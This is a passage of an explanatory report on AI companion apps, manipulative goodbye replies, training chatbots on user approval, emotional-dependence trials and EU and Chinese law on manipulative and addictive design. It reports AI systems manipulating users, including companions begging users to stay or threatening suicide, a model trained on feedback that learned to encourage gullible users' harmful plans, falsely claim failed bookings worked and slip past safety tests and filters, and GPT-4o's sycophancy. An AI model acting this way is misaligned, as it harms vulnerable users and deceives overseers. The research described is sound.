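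But participants were judging a reply to someone else, and none of them had an app to quit. The neutral reply this time was "Okay. That's all for now", which is curt and may have put people off. The "one more thing" line might have looked worse next to a warmer goodbye. People also rated the company's liability at 58 after a harmless reply, perhaps partly because they think companies should answer for their chatbots in general.

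De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are "not very good at detecting" manipulation of the "one more thing" kind. His own data are a little more encouraging, since people in the third experiment rated even that line as more manipulative than the neutral reply. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), the abstract for an April talk, adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation if they perceive an intent to manipulate, but it gives no figures. If the effect is large, teaching people to recognise this manipulation might help, although warnings about targeted political ads did not remove those ads' advantage.

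### Whether a goodbye reveals a mood

De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that a goodbye is "a voluntary signal that you're about to leave the app". It doesn't show how the user feels, because people leave when dinner is ready as well as when they are bored or upset. These replies therefore resemble EA's proposed matchmaking, since both respond to the likelihood that someone will leave.

The study provides evidence on how a companion's reply affects users' feelings, and how those feelings affect behaviour that many people were visibly trying to stop. It does not demonstrate explicit adaptation to mood. It also does not establish implicit adaptation, because the audit sent stock farewells after casual chats and the experiments assigned Jessie's reply at random.

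A companion's reply could still depend on the user's mood, because a language model bases its replies on the conversation so far, including any complaints or sadness. Researchers could test this cheaply by having GPT-4o play a lonely user, a bored one and a cheerful one, each sending the same goodbye. If the lonely user got more pleas to stay, that would be good evidence that the companion adapts to mood, whether or not anyone intended it to.

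### Evidence from 2026 on other apps and longer relationships

Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) offer a partial check on the audit in *Playing Games with My Heart*. In November 2025, they told companions on five apps that they would unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go!", and Replika and Linky asked for a reason. HiWaifu's reply was slightly guilt-inducing but ended with the character walking away. Paradot produced only a picture of the character with a blank expression.

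These were single messages, and only Replika was also in the first audit. Deleting an app is a bigger step than logging off for the night, and human customer service staff also ask people why they are cancelling. The test still suggests that such replies occur beyond the apps that De Freitas and colleagues examined.

The largest gap in the experiments is that nobody in them had a relationship with Jessie. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) helps fill it with interviews of 16 people who had dated an AI companion as young adults, some for more than a year. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats. One woman said that Replika's farewell made her "second-guess everything" when she decided to delete the app. Another participant tried to break up with a Character.ai companion, which replied with a threat of suicide. A different user had based that companion on a mentally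 ill character from a book, so the persona, rather than the app's design, may have produced the threat.

One of the interviews describes something closer to a response to mood. A man told his companion, which ran on ChatGPT, that he was tired of studying. The reply turned to whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better, and he ended up asking about the worries it expressed instead.

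Another participant described how agitation could bring in money. When she argued with her AI boyfriend on the app BIMOBIMO, it would block her and she would have to win it back. "When you're arguing, you'll use up your limits really fast," she said, meaning her free daily messages, "and then you have to pay for more." If her account is typical, a companion that starts arguments would earn its company more than a placid one, at least until users gave up. But she could not tell whether the company had planned this. Chen and Hiniker also found some participants through public posts about AI relationships, so the experiences they report may be unusual.

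Chat logs provide broader but less certain evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations went on more than twice as long after a message of romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people who were going to talk for a long time anyway may be more likely to become romantic.

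Longer use does not necessarily form a habit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day trial in which 183 people were randomly assigned to chat daily with a companion or to play word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

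## Chatbots trained on user approval, and emotional dependence

A companion app may generate messages begging users to stay because of how it was trained. Many chatbots let users rate each reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and companies can use these ratings to train the next version. The ratings are free and often help identify mistakes. But people usually rate a reply within seconds of reading it, and a reply that pleases them can still be bad for them.

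### How ratings change a chatbot

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so the same message can produce many different replies. Training on ratings uses that variation in a loop:

1. People talk to the current version and rate some of its replies.
2. The company sorts those replies into liked and disliked.
3. Software adjusts the model so that replies like the liked ones become more probable and replies like the disliked ones less so.
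4. The company releases the adjusted version and collects new ratings.

Suppose a man who has given up drinking tells a chatbot that he wants a beer after an awful day. Out of 100 replies, 95 might encourage him to hold on and five might tell him he has earned one. If people in his position tend to prefer the second kind, training on their approval might raise it to 15 in 100, giving the next round of training more such replies to reward. This is implicit mood adaptation, because the reply he prefers depends on his mood.

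### Learning to target 2% of users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in repeated rounds, rewarding it only for approval from simulated users. The small model had already been through safety training, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

| Simulated user | What the model learned to do |
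|---|---|
| Tells a therapy chatbot about wanting to take drugs, steal or be violent | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Asks for a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Say the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks |
| Asks a political question that reveals an opinion | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

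At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rather hear a difficult truth. The researchers therefore made most of the therapy users sensible and left a small share "gameable", meaning harmful replies could win their approval. The conversations included background hints that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else proper advice. It also did so in a version without the hints about gullibility.

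A hypothetical example shows why so few users can matter. Suppose responsible replies please 80% of sensible users and 20% of gameable ones, while harmful replies please 10% of sensible users and 90% of gameable ones. Overall approval is 78.8% if everyone gets responsible replies and 11.6% if everyone gets harmful ones. It is highest, at 80.2%, if only the gameable 2% get harmful replies. A company that looked only at overall approval would see a small improvement.

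In this experiment, the model responded to a lasting trait, gullibility, rather than a passing mood. A model trained the same way could presumably learn to respond to moods that show in what people write, but Williams and colleagues did not test that.

### Safeguards that failed

They tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety-training examples into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a company could have concluded that the problem was solved.

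The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations with harmful replies before each round of training. This worked better, but none of the four versions tested worked in every setting. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to discourage users from travelling instead, which is harder to detect.

Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy (flattering people or agreeing with them too readily) often missed the damage. When only 2% of users were people whose approval could be gamed, the trained model scored the same as the original.

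Language models played the users in these experiments, so no real person rated the replies, and the researchers chose situations in which harmful replies would be popular. The study therefore shows what this training can do if such users exist, but it doesn't measure how many there are. The models were small, though the same behaviour appeared in a larger one with 27 billion parameters. Training over conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to make the behaviour noticeably worse, so the study provides little evidence about chatbots that plan ahead.

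### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI soon had a similar problem with real users. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong, and they changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

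According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version not only flattered people but was also "fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the problem worse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, another OpenAI statement, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

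Before the release, expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, but the company's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the small group of users who tried it liked it.

This account supports Williams and colleagues' concern, but it doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed to the flattery. OpenAI calls it an early assessment and doesn't describe retraining the model without the ratings to see whether the flattery disappeared.

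Withdrawing the update can't have solved the whole problem, either, because the first signs came before it. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reports that in March OpenAI's leaders received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The newspaper found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases are alarming, but they cannot show how often ChatGPT causes such crises or how many of these people would have had one anyway.

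### The trial by OpenAI and MIT

By then OpenAI had run a trial on emotional dependence, which means relying on a product for comfort or company in a way that is hard to cut back or that displaces other relationships. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the results in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice.

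| Result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Loneliness fell slightly overall, and so did socialising with other people | Before and after, with no group that went without a chatbot |
| People used the neutral voice for 5.56 minutes a day and the engaging voice for 6.16, compared with 4.35 for text | Random assignment |
| Voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users | Random assignment, adjusted for time spent |
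| People given personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own | Random assignment, adjusted for time spent |
| People who used ChatGPT for longer were lonelier, more dependent and socialised less | Correlation only |

The trial cannot show that ChatGPT reduced loneliness, because everyone used it. A holiday or a change of season might explain the first result.

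The adjustment for time spent also weakens the comparison between voice and text. People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for 42% longer than people using text, though part of that may be because speaking takes longer than reading. If long use is harmful, comparing people who spent equal time leaves out the harm the voice does by prolonging use. The differences in loneliness were tiny in any case, apparently 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4.

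Heavy use and loneliness may be linked because ChatGPT made people lonelier or because lonely people talked to it more. Even the heaviest user in the trial averaged only 28 minutes a day, so it provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours. They may account for much of the risk. In a parallel analysis of more than 3 million conversations, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges.

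The results led OpenAI's safety researchers to suggest reminding people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and that the idea stalled for months.

Participants in the trial also said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, report that among people given personal topics, preference for a human fell by 10.3% and preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. Both preferences hardly changed among people given non-personal topics. Because topics were assigned at random, this is good evidence that the personal conversations caused the shift, although people may not act on their stated preferences. Oddly, the group given personal topics scored lower on dependence than people who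 chose their own. Perhaps they had become happier to confide in a chatbot without minding much when it was unavailable.

### Warmth that people want more and like less

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether making a chatbot warmer makes users more attached to it. The researchers created five versions of one model by adding different amounts of a "steering vector", a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal calculations. The warmest versions joked, talked about their supposed feelings and showed interest in the user, while the coldest were formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks.

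In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with a warm version reported more sadness when conversations ended (6 points) and more desire for AI companionship in future (5.8 points). Their emotional and social health was no better.

This is a problem for training on ratings, because people rate warmth most highly when it is new. Moderate warmth was the most appealing and produced the most attachment, so a company that trained for early approval could end up close to that level of warmth.

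Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependence because they grew sadder when conversations ended but liked the model less. A warm version added about one such person for every 23 people who used it. The dependence label may be too broad, since the sadness rose mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access.

Shi and colleagues propose limiting what chatbots remember from emotional conversations because, they argue, memory speeds up attachment. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants, again chosen at random, a version with memory, and it mostly made no difference. Limiting warmth might therefore do more than limiting memory.

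### Whether chatbots relieve loneliness

Chatbots can make people feel better for a while. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, cite several studies in which companions reduced loneliness or helped people feel heard. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people felt 2.5 points better after talking to a warm version of a chatbot than to a cold one, but the benefit faded over the month. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that the 21-day trial comparing a companion with word games found no overall effect on loneliness.

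Evidence on longer use is less encouraging but also less certain. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.ai, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who were still using chatbots intensively spent less time with others in person and had lower wellbeing. The association was small, and the second survey measured all three at once, so it can't show which came first. Someone whose friends had moved away, for example, might have become unhappy and then turned to a chatbot.

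Taking chatbots away from people is a better test of cause and effect. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used software to block more than 30 assistants. The two-week group became 0.10 SD less lonely relative to the one-day group, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also saw more people in person, but their emotional state did not change significantly.

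Most of these people (84%) used AI most often for productivity rather than company. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI. A chatbot may therefore increase loneliness slightly even without emotional tactics.

The benefit was no greater for people who normally spent more time with AI each day. If time spent were the main cause of loneliness, heavy users should have gained most from stopping, so this result counts against interpreting the OpenAI and MIT correlation as causal. People with older accounts did benefit more.

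Two weeks after the experiment, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 SD. This lasting effect is less certain because 76% of the two-week group answered the follow-up survey, compared with 66% of the one-day group. Participants also knew what they had given up, and may have made a special effort to see people.

The trials suggest that, for most users, chatbots briefly improve mood and either have little lasting effect on loneliness or slightly increase it. The trials were not designed to detect severe dependence in a small minority of users.

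### Measuring dependence in current models

OpenAI estimates how common strong emotional attachment is by searching conversations for signs of it. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show potentially heightened emotional attachment. Software that looks for such rare signs will flag some people wrongly, and it may miss people who never mention their attachment.

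OpenAI also tests its models with simulated users who try to draw out bad replies over a long conversation. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the share of replies that followed the company's rules on emotional reliance.

| Model | Replies within the rules |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% |

Newer models do not always score better on this test, although OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI deliberately made the test hard, so failures should be much rarer in ordinary use. A model that scores well avoids certain replies, but its users may still become dependent on it.

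Asking users about their dependence has problems too. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that some existing questionnaires did not match young adults' own accounts of their dependence on AI, particularly on time spent. A chatbot's warmth is also a poor guide to whether it is supportive. Models built for role-play ranked near the bottom in *CompanionBench* (2026), which tests whether chatbots offer real support or only sound caring.

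### What OpenAI says it optimises for

OpenAI's rules now say that its models should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they came to do. But it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

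Return visits are still a form of engagement, and they don't always show that a product helps its users. Kirk and colleagues' participants became more attached to warm chatbots even as they found them less and less engaging, so some people may come back every day to a product that does them little good. OpenAI could check by paying a random sample of daily users to stay away for two weeks, as Zhao and colleagues did, and then asking how much they wanted ChatGPT back and what they had missed.

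## European Union law on manipulation, emotion recognition and addictive design

The European Union has two laws in force that affect products which adapt to users' moods. The AI Act bans some manipulative uses of artificial intelligence and restricts emotion recognition, and the Digital Services Act sets duties for online platforms. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a third, the Digital Fairness Act. It would extend consumer law to manipulative interfaces and addictive features, but the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text.

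### Manipulation under the AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the uses of AI that the EU forbids outright. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and breaking it can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To break the ban on manipulation, an AI system must meet four conditions:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
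2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. Someone therefore makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. It requires no manipulative technique, but the system must still materially distort behaviour and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An insecure 14-year-old qualifies because of her age. These grounds do not include sadness, loneliness or exhaustion, so an adult who is miserable after a break-up probably has to rely on the first ban.

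Neither ban requires a company to have intended harm. In guidelines published in February 2025, the Commission accepts that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training, for example because they win approval from the people rating it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues found something similar when they trained chatbots on simulated users' approval.

The harm condition is much harder to meet. The guidelines give the example of a music service that reads listeners' emotions and plays songs to match, while avoiding too many depressing ones. The Commission considers this lawful because it is unlikely to cause significant harm. But it would ban a game that studies each child's behaviour and uses unpredictable, personalised rewards to encourage compulsive play.

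Most of the effects researchers have measured, such as an extra minute with a companion or a brief rise in anger at a post, are closer to the music service. The Act's recitals (the explanatory notes at the front of an EU law) allow for harm that builds up over time, but a regulator would need evidence from months of use, and few studies last that long.

### When inferring a mood counts as emotion recognition

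The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data, such as facial images, come from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. According to the guidelines, typing rhythm counts as biometric data, but the meaning of what someone types does not.

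| What the system reads | Example | Biometric data? |
|---|---|---|
| Face | A game with a camera | Yes |
| Tone of voice | Spotify's patent | Yes |
| How long someone holds down each key | The stress detector on the French shopping site | Yes, under the guidelines |
| The words of a post | Facebook's 2017 analysis of teenagers | No |
| Replies, clicks and deleted photos | X's reply predictor | Probably not |

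This definition poorly reflects how much a company knows about its users' emotions. Software that infers emotions from faces is only moderately accurate, while a platform with years of someone's posts and replies may have a good idea of what upsets them. Yet the platform can stay outside the rules on emotion recognition as long as it doesn't use the camera or microphone.

The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer can't use webcams to check whether staff look bored, for example. The ban would not cover software that searches their emails for angry wording, though privacy law might still forbid it.

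Elsewhere emotion recognition is legal, but Article 50 requires anyone using such a system to tell the people exposed to it. Under the Act's original timetable, this duty began on 2 August 2026. The Act also lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use, which brings heavier duties such as risk management and human oversight. Those were due to start on the same day, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The proposal did not delay the duty to inform people.

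The experiment with warnings about targeted political ads suggests that a notice may not protect people much. A notice would at least let a player cover the camera.

### What the Digital Services Act requires of platforms

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. The ban excludes anything that consumer or data protection law already covers (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

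The Commission has used Article 25 at least once. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because it judged that the paid blue tick misled people about whether an account was genuine. This kind of deception is easier to prove than the exploitation of a user's mood.

Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess each year whether their services pose risks to society, including serious harm to people's physical or mental wellbeing, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. They must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. The law doesn't make that version the default, so users have to choose it.

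The Commission has also issued guidelines on protecting children. According to *Digital Regulation*, a guide from the law firm Osborne Clarke, they advise platforms to turn off autoplay, push notifications and "streaks" (rewards for using an app several days in a row) by default, and to give more weight to what children say they want than to how they behave. That second change would make a system that runs a child's feed learn less from angry replies.

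In February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the law. It objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and said that TikTok might have to change its basic design. A preliminary finding resembles a formal charge, which the company can answer before the Commission decides. TikTok rejected the finding. A case that the Commission opened on Facebook and Instagram in May 2024 also partly concerns addictive design, and *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions proceedings against Snapchat over the same issue.

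Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that existing law already deals with these harms, according to EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. Their argument would be more convincing if regulators had finished more cases. Even the technology trade association CCIA Europe, which opposes the new proposal, says existing rules "have yet to be consistently enforced".

### The Digital Fairness Act and the off switch

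The Digital Fairness Act would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. Article 10 would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Its wording resembles that of the Digital Services Act, but the ban would apply to any business with an online interface, including games and chatbots. The act would prohibit ten practices in all circumstances, among them fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The Commission could add to this list without a new law.

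Another clause could matter more for products that sell attention. It would make continuing to use a service a "transactional decision", as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. Lawyers had already interpreted the old directive this way, but the new law would settle the matter. A company that manipulates someone into scrolling for another hour could then be breaking consumer law even if that person buys nothing.

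Article 17 deals with addictive features. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) gives autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and certain interactions with AI as examples. Companies could keep these features but would have to let users turn them off. The duty would cover features designed to encourage compulsive use and those that a company could reasonably foresee would do so, even if it didn't intend that effect.

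The mention of AI interactions could bring in companions that beg users not to leave. How an off switch would work for them is less obvious, since a plea is something the chatbot writes and not a separate feature like autoplay. The developer might have to offer a setting that makes the companion accept a goodbye. The ban on repeated attempts to reverse a decision might not help, because a companion may beg only once. (China's rules for AI companions go further and require providers to detect dependence.)

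In the most serious cross-border cases, the Commission could investigate companies itself and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. The law would start to apply 12 months after it enters into force.

The proposed EU KIDS Act, published a few weeks earlier, also tackles addictive design. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) write in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term in their operative provisions, the parts that create legal duties. The Digital Fairness Act leaves age checks to the KIDS Act, so how well it protects children may also depend on the KIDS Act.

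### Loot boxes and virtual currencies

The most specific rules would apply to games. Companies would have to show the real-money price of items bought with virtual currency, and keep such currencies off by default for minors unless a parent approves. They could not sell loot boxes to under-18s, and would have to show everyone else the odds and let them turn loot boxes off.

Another rule would ban "pay-to-progress" and "pay-to-win" mechanisms for minors. It seems to cover the gates in the puzzle game that Ascarza and colleagues studied, where players had to pay or wait to continue. The company could probably no longer sell children a way past them, but it could still lower the game's difficulty to draw back children who had been playing less.

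Petrov (2026), in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*, says the biggest open question is how many games would count as aimed at minors. Under a leaked draft described in Mobilegamer.biz's *EU’s draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes* (2026), minors would be a significant part of a game's audience if they made up at least 25% of it. An age rating suitable for under-18s, meaning any rating below 18, could also count as evidence that a game is aimed at them. However, the draft's rules for minors would apply only when a company was "aware with reasonable certainty" that a player was under 18, so an adult playing the same game could still buy a loot box. The published version may differ.

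Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026) reports that two European games trade bodies called the restrictions "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate" and warned that they would be "game over" for the industry. Free-to-play games depend on in-game currencies, so some companies could lose a lot of money. But the trade bodies' members sell these items, and an adult who wants a loot box could still buy one by leaving the setting unchanged.

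### The missing ban on exploitative advertising

The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes a mandate to tackle online profiling, "especially where consumer vulnerabilities are exploited for commercial purposes". The campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi) had warned in *A fair digital future at risk* that personalisation can exploit emotional vulnerabilities. The Commission's impact assessment of the options for a new law favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits such vulnerabilities. But Article 12, which covers personalised ads, contains no such ban, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

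According to the blog, Article 12 bans ads based on profiling only when the business knows with reasonable certainty that the person is a minor, or when it uses especially sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or politics. The Digital Services Act already imposes similar rules on online platforms.

Facebook allegedly showed beauty ads to girls who had just deleted a selfie. Showing such an ad to a girl the company knows is 15 is illegal, but showing it to a 19-year-old probably isn't illegal under Article 12, because a deleted photo is not in itself sensitive data.

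Other parts of consumer law might still protect her. Under the 2005 directive, one sign of an aggressive practice is that a business knowingly exploits a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair someone's judgement. The Commission says the new law keeps the substance of these rules. But a bad evening may not be serious enough, and if the advertising software has learned by itself that make-up sells better after a deletion, the company can say it did not know.

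### Objections from three sides

Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at European Digital Rights, welcomes the list of banned practices but thinks an off switch leaves too much work to users. She compares it to cookie banners, which companies made difficult to get through. The Commission considered making addictive features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience.

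The default could matter a lot. If only one user in ten ever changes the setting, a rule that requires only an off switch would leave the feature on for 90% of users, while a rule that requires it to be off by default would leave it on for 10%. Domínguez de Olazábal notes that 58% of consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in to such features. This is limited evidence of what users want, because it leaves out respondents who opposed action, and people who answer EU consultations are not typical users.

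She also worries that companies will use the off switch as a defence. A manipulative feature might break Article 10 even if users can turn it off, but she thinks the text needs to make this clear. A policy brief from the DSA Observatory (2026), written before the proposal, suggested blacklisting some addictive practices along with the deceptive ones, but the Commission's blacklist covers only the deceptive ones.

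Sibony and colleagues, who study consumer law, are more positive. They like the Commission's power to update the list of banned digital practices and want to extend it to offline practices. They also welcome the idea that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances, and not only from belonging to a group such as children or disabled people. Domínguez de Olazábal is less satisfied with this part. In her view, exhaustion, emotional distress and loneliness can all change how people respond to commercial pressure, but the proposal covers only circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment".

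The industry objects to the same clause for the opposite reason. *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026) sets out CCIA Europe's argument that businesses could have to monitor people's behaviour to find out who is vulnerable. This is a dilemma, because a company that knows when its users are distressed can also exploit that knowledge. However, the articles on personalised ads and prices state that businesses need not collect more data to identify vulnerable people. The simplest way to extend that principle would be to ban certain tactics for everyone, so that companies would not need to know who was distressed.

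CCIA Europe also fears that the ban on repeated prompts could prohibit reminders to turn on two-step login. This seems like a fair criticism of the drafting, and an exception for security messages would fix it.

ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, makes a more basic objection, arguing that "addictive design" is a made-up category. It says that social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder, and that by a standard of "excessive" use, books and television might be addictive too. ITIF is right that the term is vague, and the trials described earlier mostly found no effect of altered feeds on wellbeing. But the World Health Organization does recognise gaming disorder. More importantly, people can want autoplay off without having a disorder, and an off switch is little inconvenience to those who enjoy the feature.

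### A game with a camera and a feed that learns from replies

Suppose a single-player game uses a camera to detect frustration in the player's face, and responds by either making the level easier or offering extra lives for sale. Suppose also that a very large social platform ranks posts by the chance that the user will reply. The platform does not measure emotion, but it has learned to show irritated users more provocative posts.

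| | Game | Feed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, emotion recognition | Applies, so players must know about it | Probably does not apply |
| AI Act, bans on manipulation | Apply only if significant harm is likely | Apply only if significant harm is likely |
| Digital Services Act | Probably does not apply | Applies, including risk assessment and a feed without profiling |
| Digital Fairness Act, if adopted | Ban on manipulative interfaces, rules on purchases, perhaps an off switch | Ban on manipulative interfaces, off switch for some features |

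The publisher's duties under the AI Act depend on where people play the game. When people play at home, the publisher may detect their frustration as long as it tells them. If the software runs entirely on the player's computer, the publisher might argue that it only supplied the software and so doesn't have to tell them. The duty to inform falls on whoever uses the system, and people who use it privately are exempt. In a classroom, a learning game that detected frustration would probably be illegal, even if it used this information only to help pupils who were stuck.

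The publisher could avoid the rules on emotion recognition by removing the camera and counting failed attempts instead. Little might change for the player, since repeated defeats are also a decent sign of frustration and the game could offer extra lives at the same moment. The switch would make less difference under the Digital Fairness Act. The ban on pay-to-win items would probably prevent a sale to a child whichever method the game used. An adult would have to rely on the general ban on manipulation, and a regulator would have to show that an offer after a defeat does more than ordinary advertising.

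The rules on emotion recognition don't apply to the feed, but the Digital Services Act does. The feed's owner must consider whether ranking by replies harms users' mental wellbeing, and must offer a feed without profiling. A chronological version might well contain less anger, as Twitter's did, but users would have to know about it and prefer it, and they would still be following any accounts the algorithm had introduced. A smaller platform with the same algorithm would have neither duty.

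Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act would also apply to smaller platforms, but its effect on the feed depends on which features count as addictive. If only endless scrolling counts, users could turn it off and still see infuriating posts, ranked as before. If the ranking counts, platforms would have to let users turn off the part that learns from their replies.

To apply Article 17 to the ranking, a regulator would have to show that the platform designed it to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably have foreseen that it would. Platforms' own tests are the obvious source of evidence, but showing that a ranking angers people doesn't prove that they use the platform compulsively. X would struggle to deny knowing about the anger, given what its former head of product has said publicly about ragebait.

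## China's rules for AI companions and American laws and lawsuits

Since 15 July 2026, China has required AI companions to let users leave when they say goodbye. The rule is part of the interim measures on human-like AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued in April with four other government bodies. The European Union is still debating rules that might require the same. American states have passed narrower laws on companions, and much of the pressure on social media companies in the United States has come from lawsuits.

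### What China's measures cover

The law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) gives a full Japanese translation of China's interim measures on human-like AI services. The measures apply to AI services that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication, and offer the public in China continuous emotional interaction. They exempt customer service, work assistants, teaching tools and similar services, unless these also provide continuous emotional interaction.

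The word "continuous" was not in the draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) published in December. Adding it probably exempts a general chatbot that comforts someone once after a bad day, but one that remembers the bad day and asks about it every evening could still be covered. Ordinary social media feeds fall outside the definition because they don't imitate a person, even if they make people angry.

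The measures don't protect people outside China either, including users of Talkie, one of the apps that De Freitas and colleagues' audit found pressured users to stay. Talkie is the overseas version of Xingye, a Chinese app, according to Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (2026). The measures do cover Xingye's users in China.

### Dependence as a goal, and the right to leave

Article 10 forbids companies from running a service with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing addiction and dependence. A company could answer that its only goal was to please users. Experiments by Williams, Carroll and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could learn to exploit people even if that were true.

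Article 8 partly closes that gap because it deals with conduct. It bans pandering to users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships are damaged, and it bans emotionally manipulating them into unreasonable decisions against their interests. Unlike the EU's AI Act, Article 8 doesn't require significant harm, but a regulator would still have to prove that a chatbot damaged a friendship or a marriage, which sounds hard.

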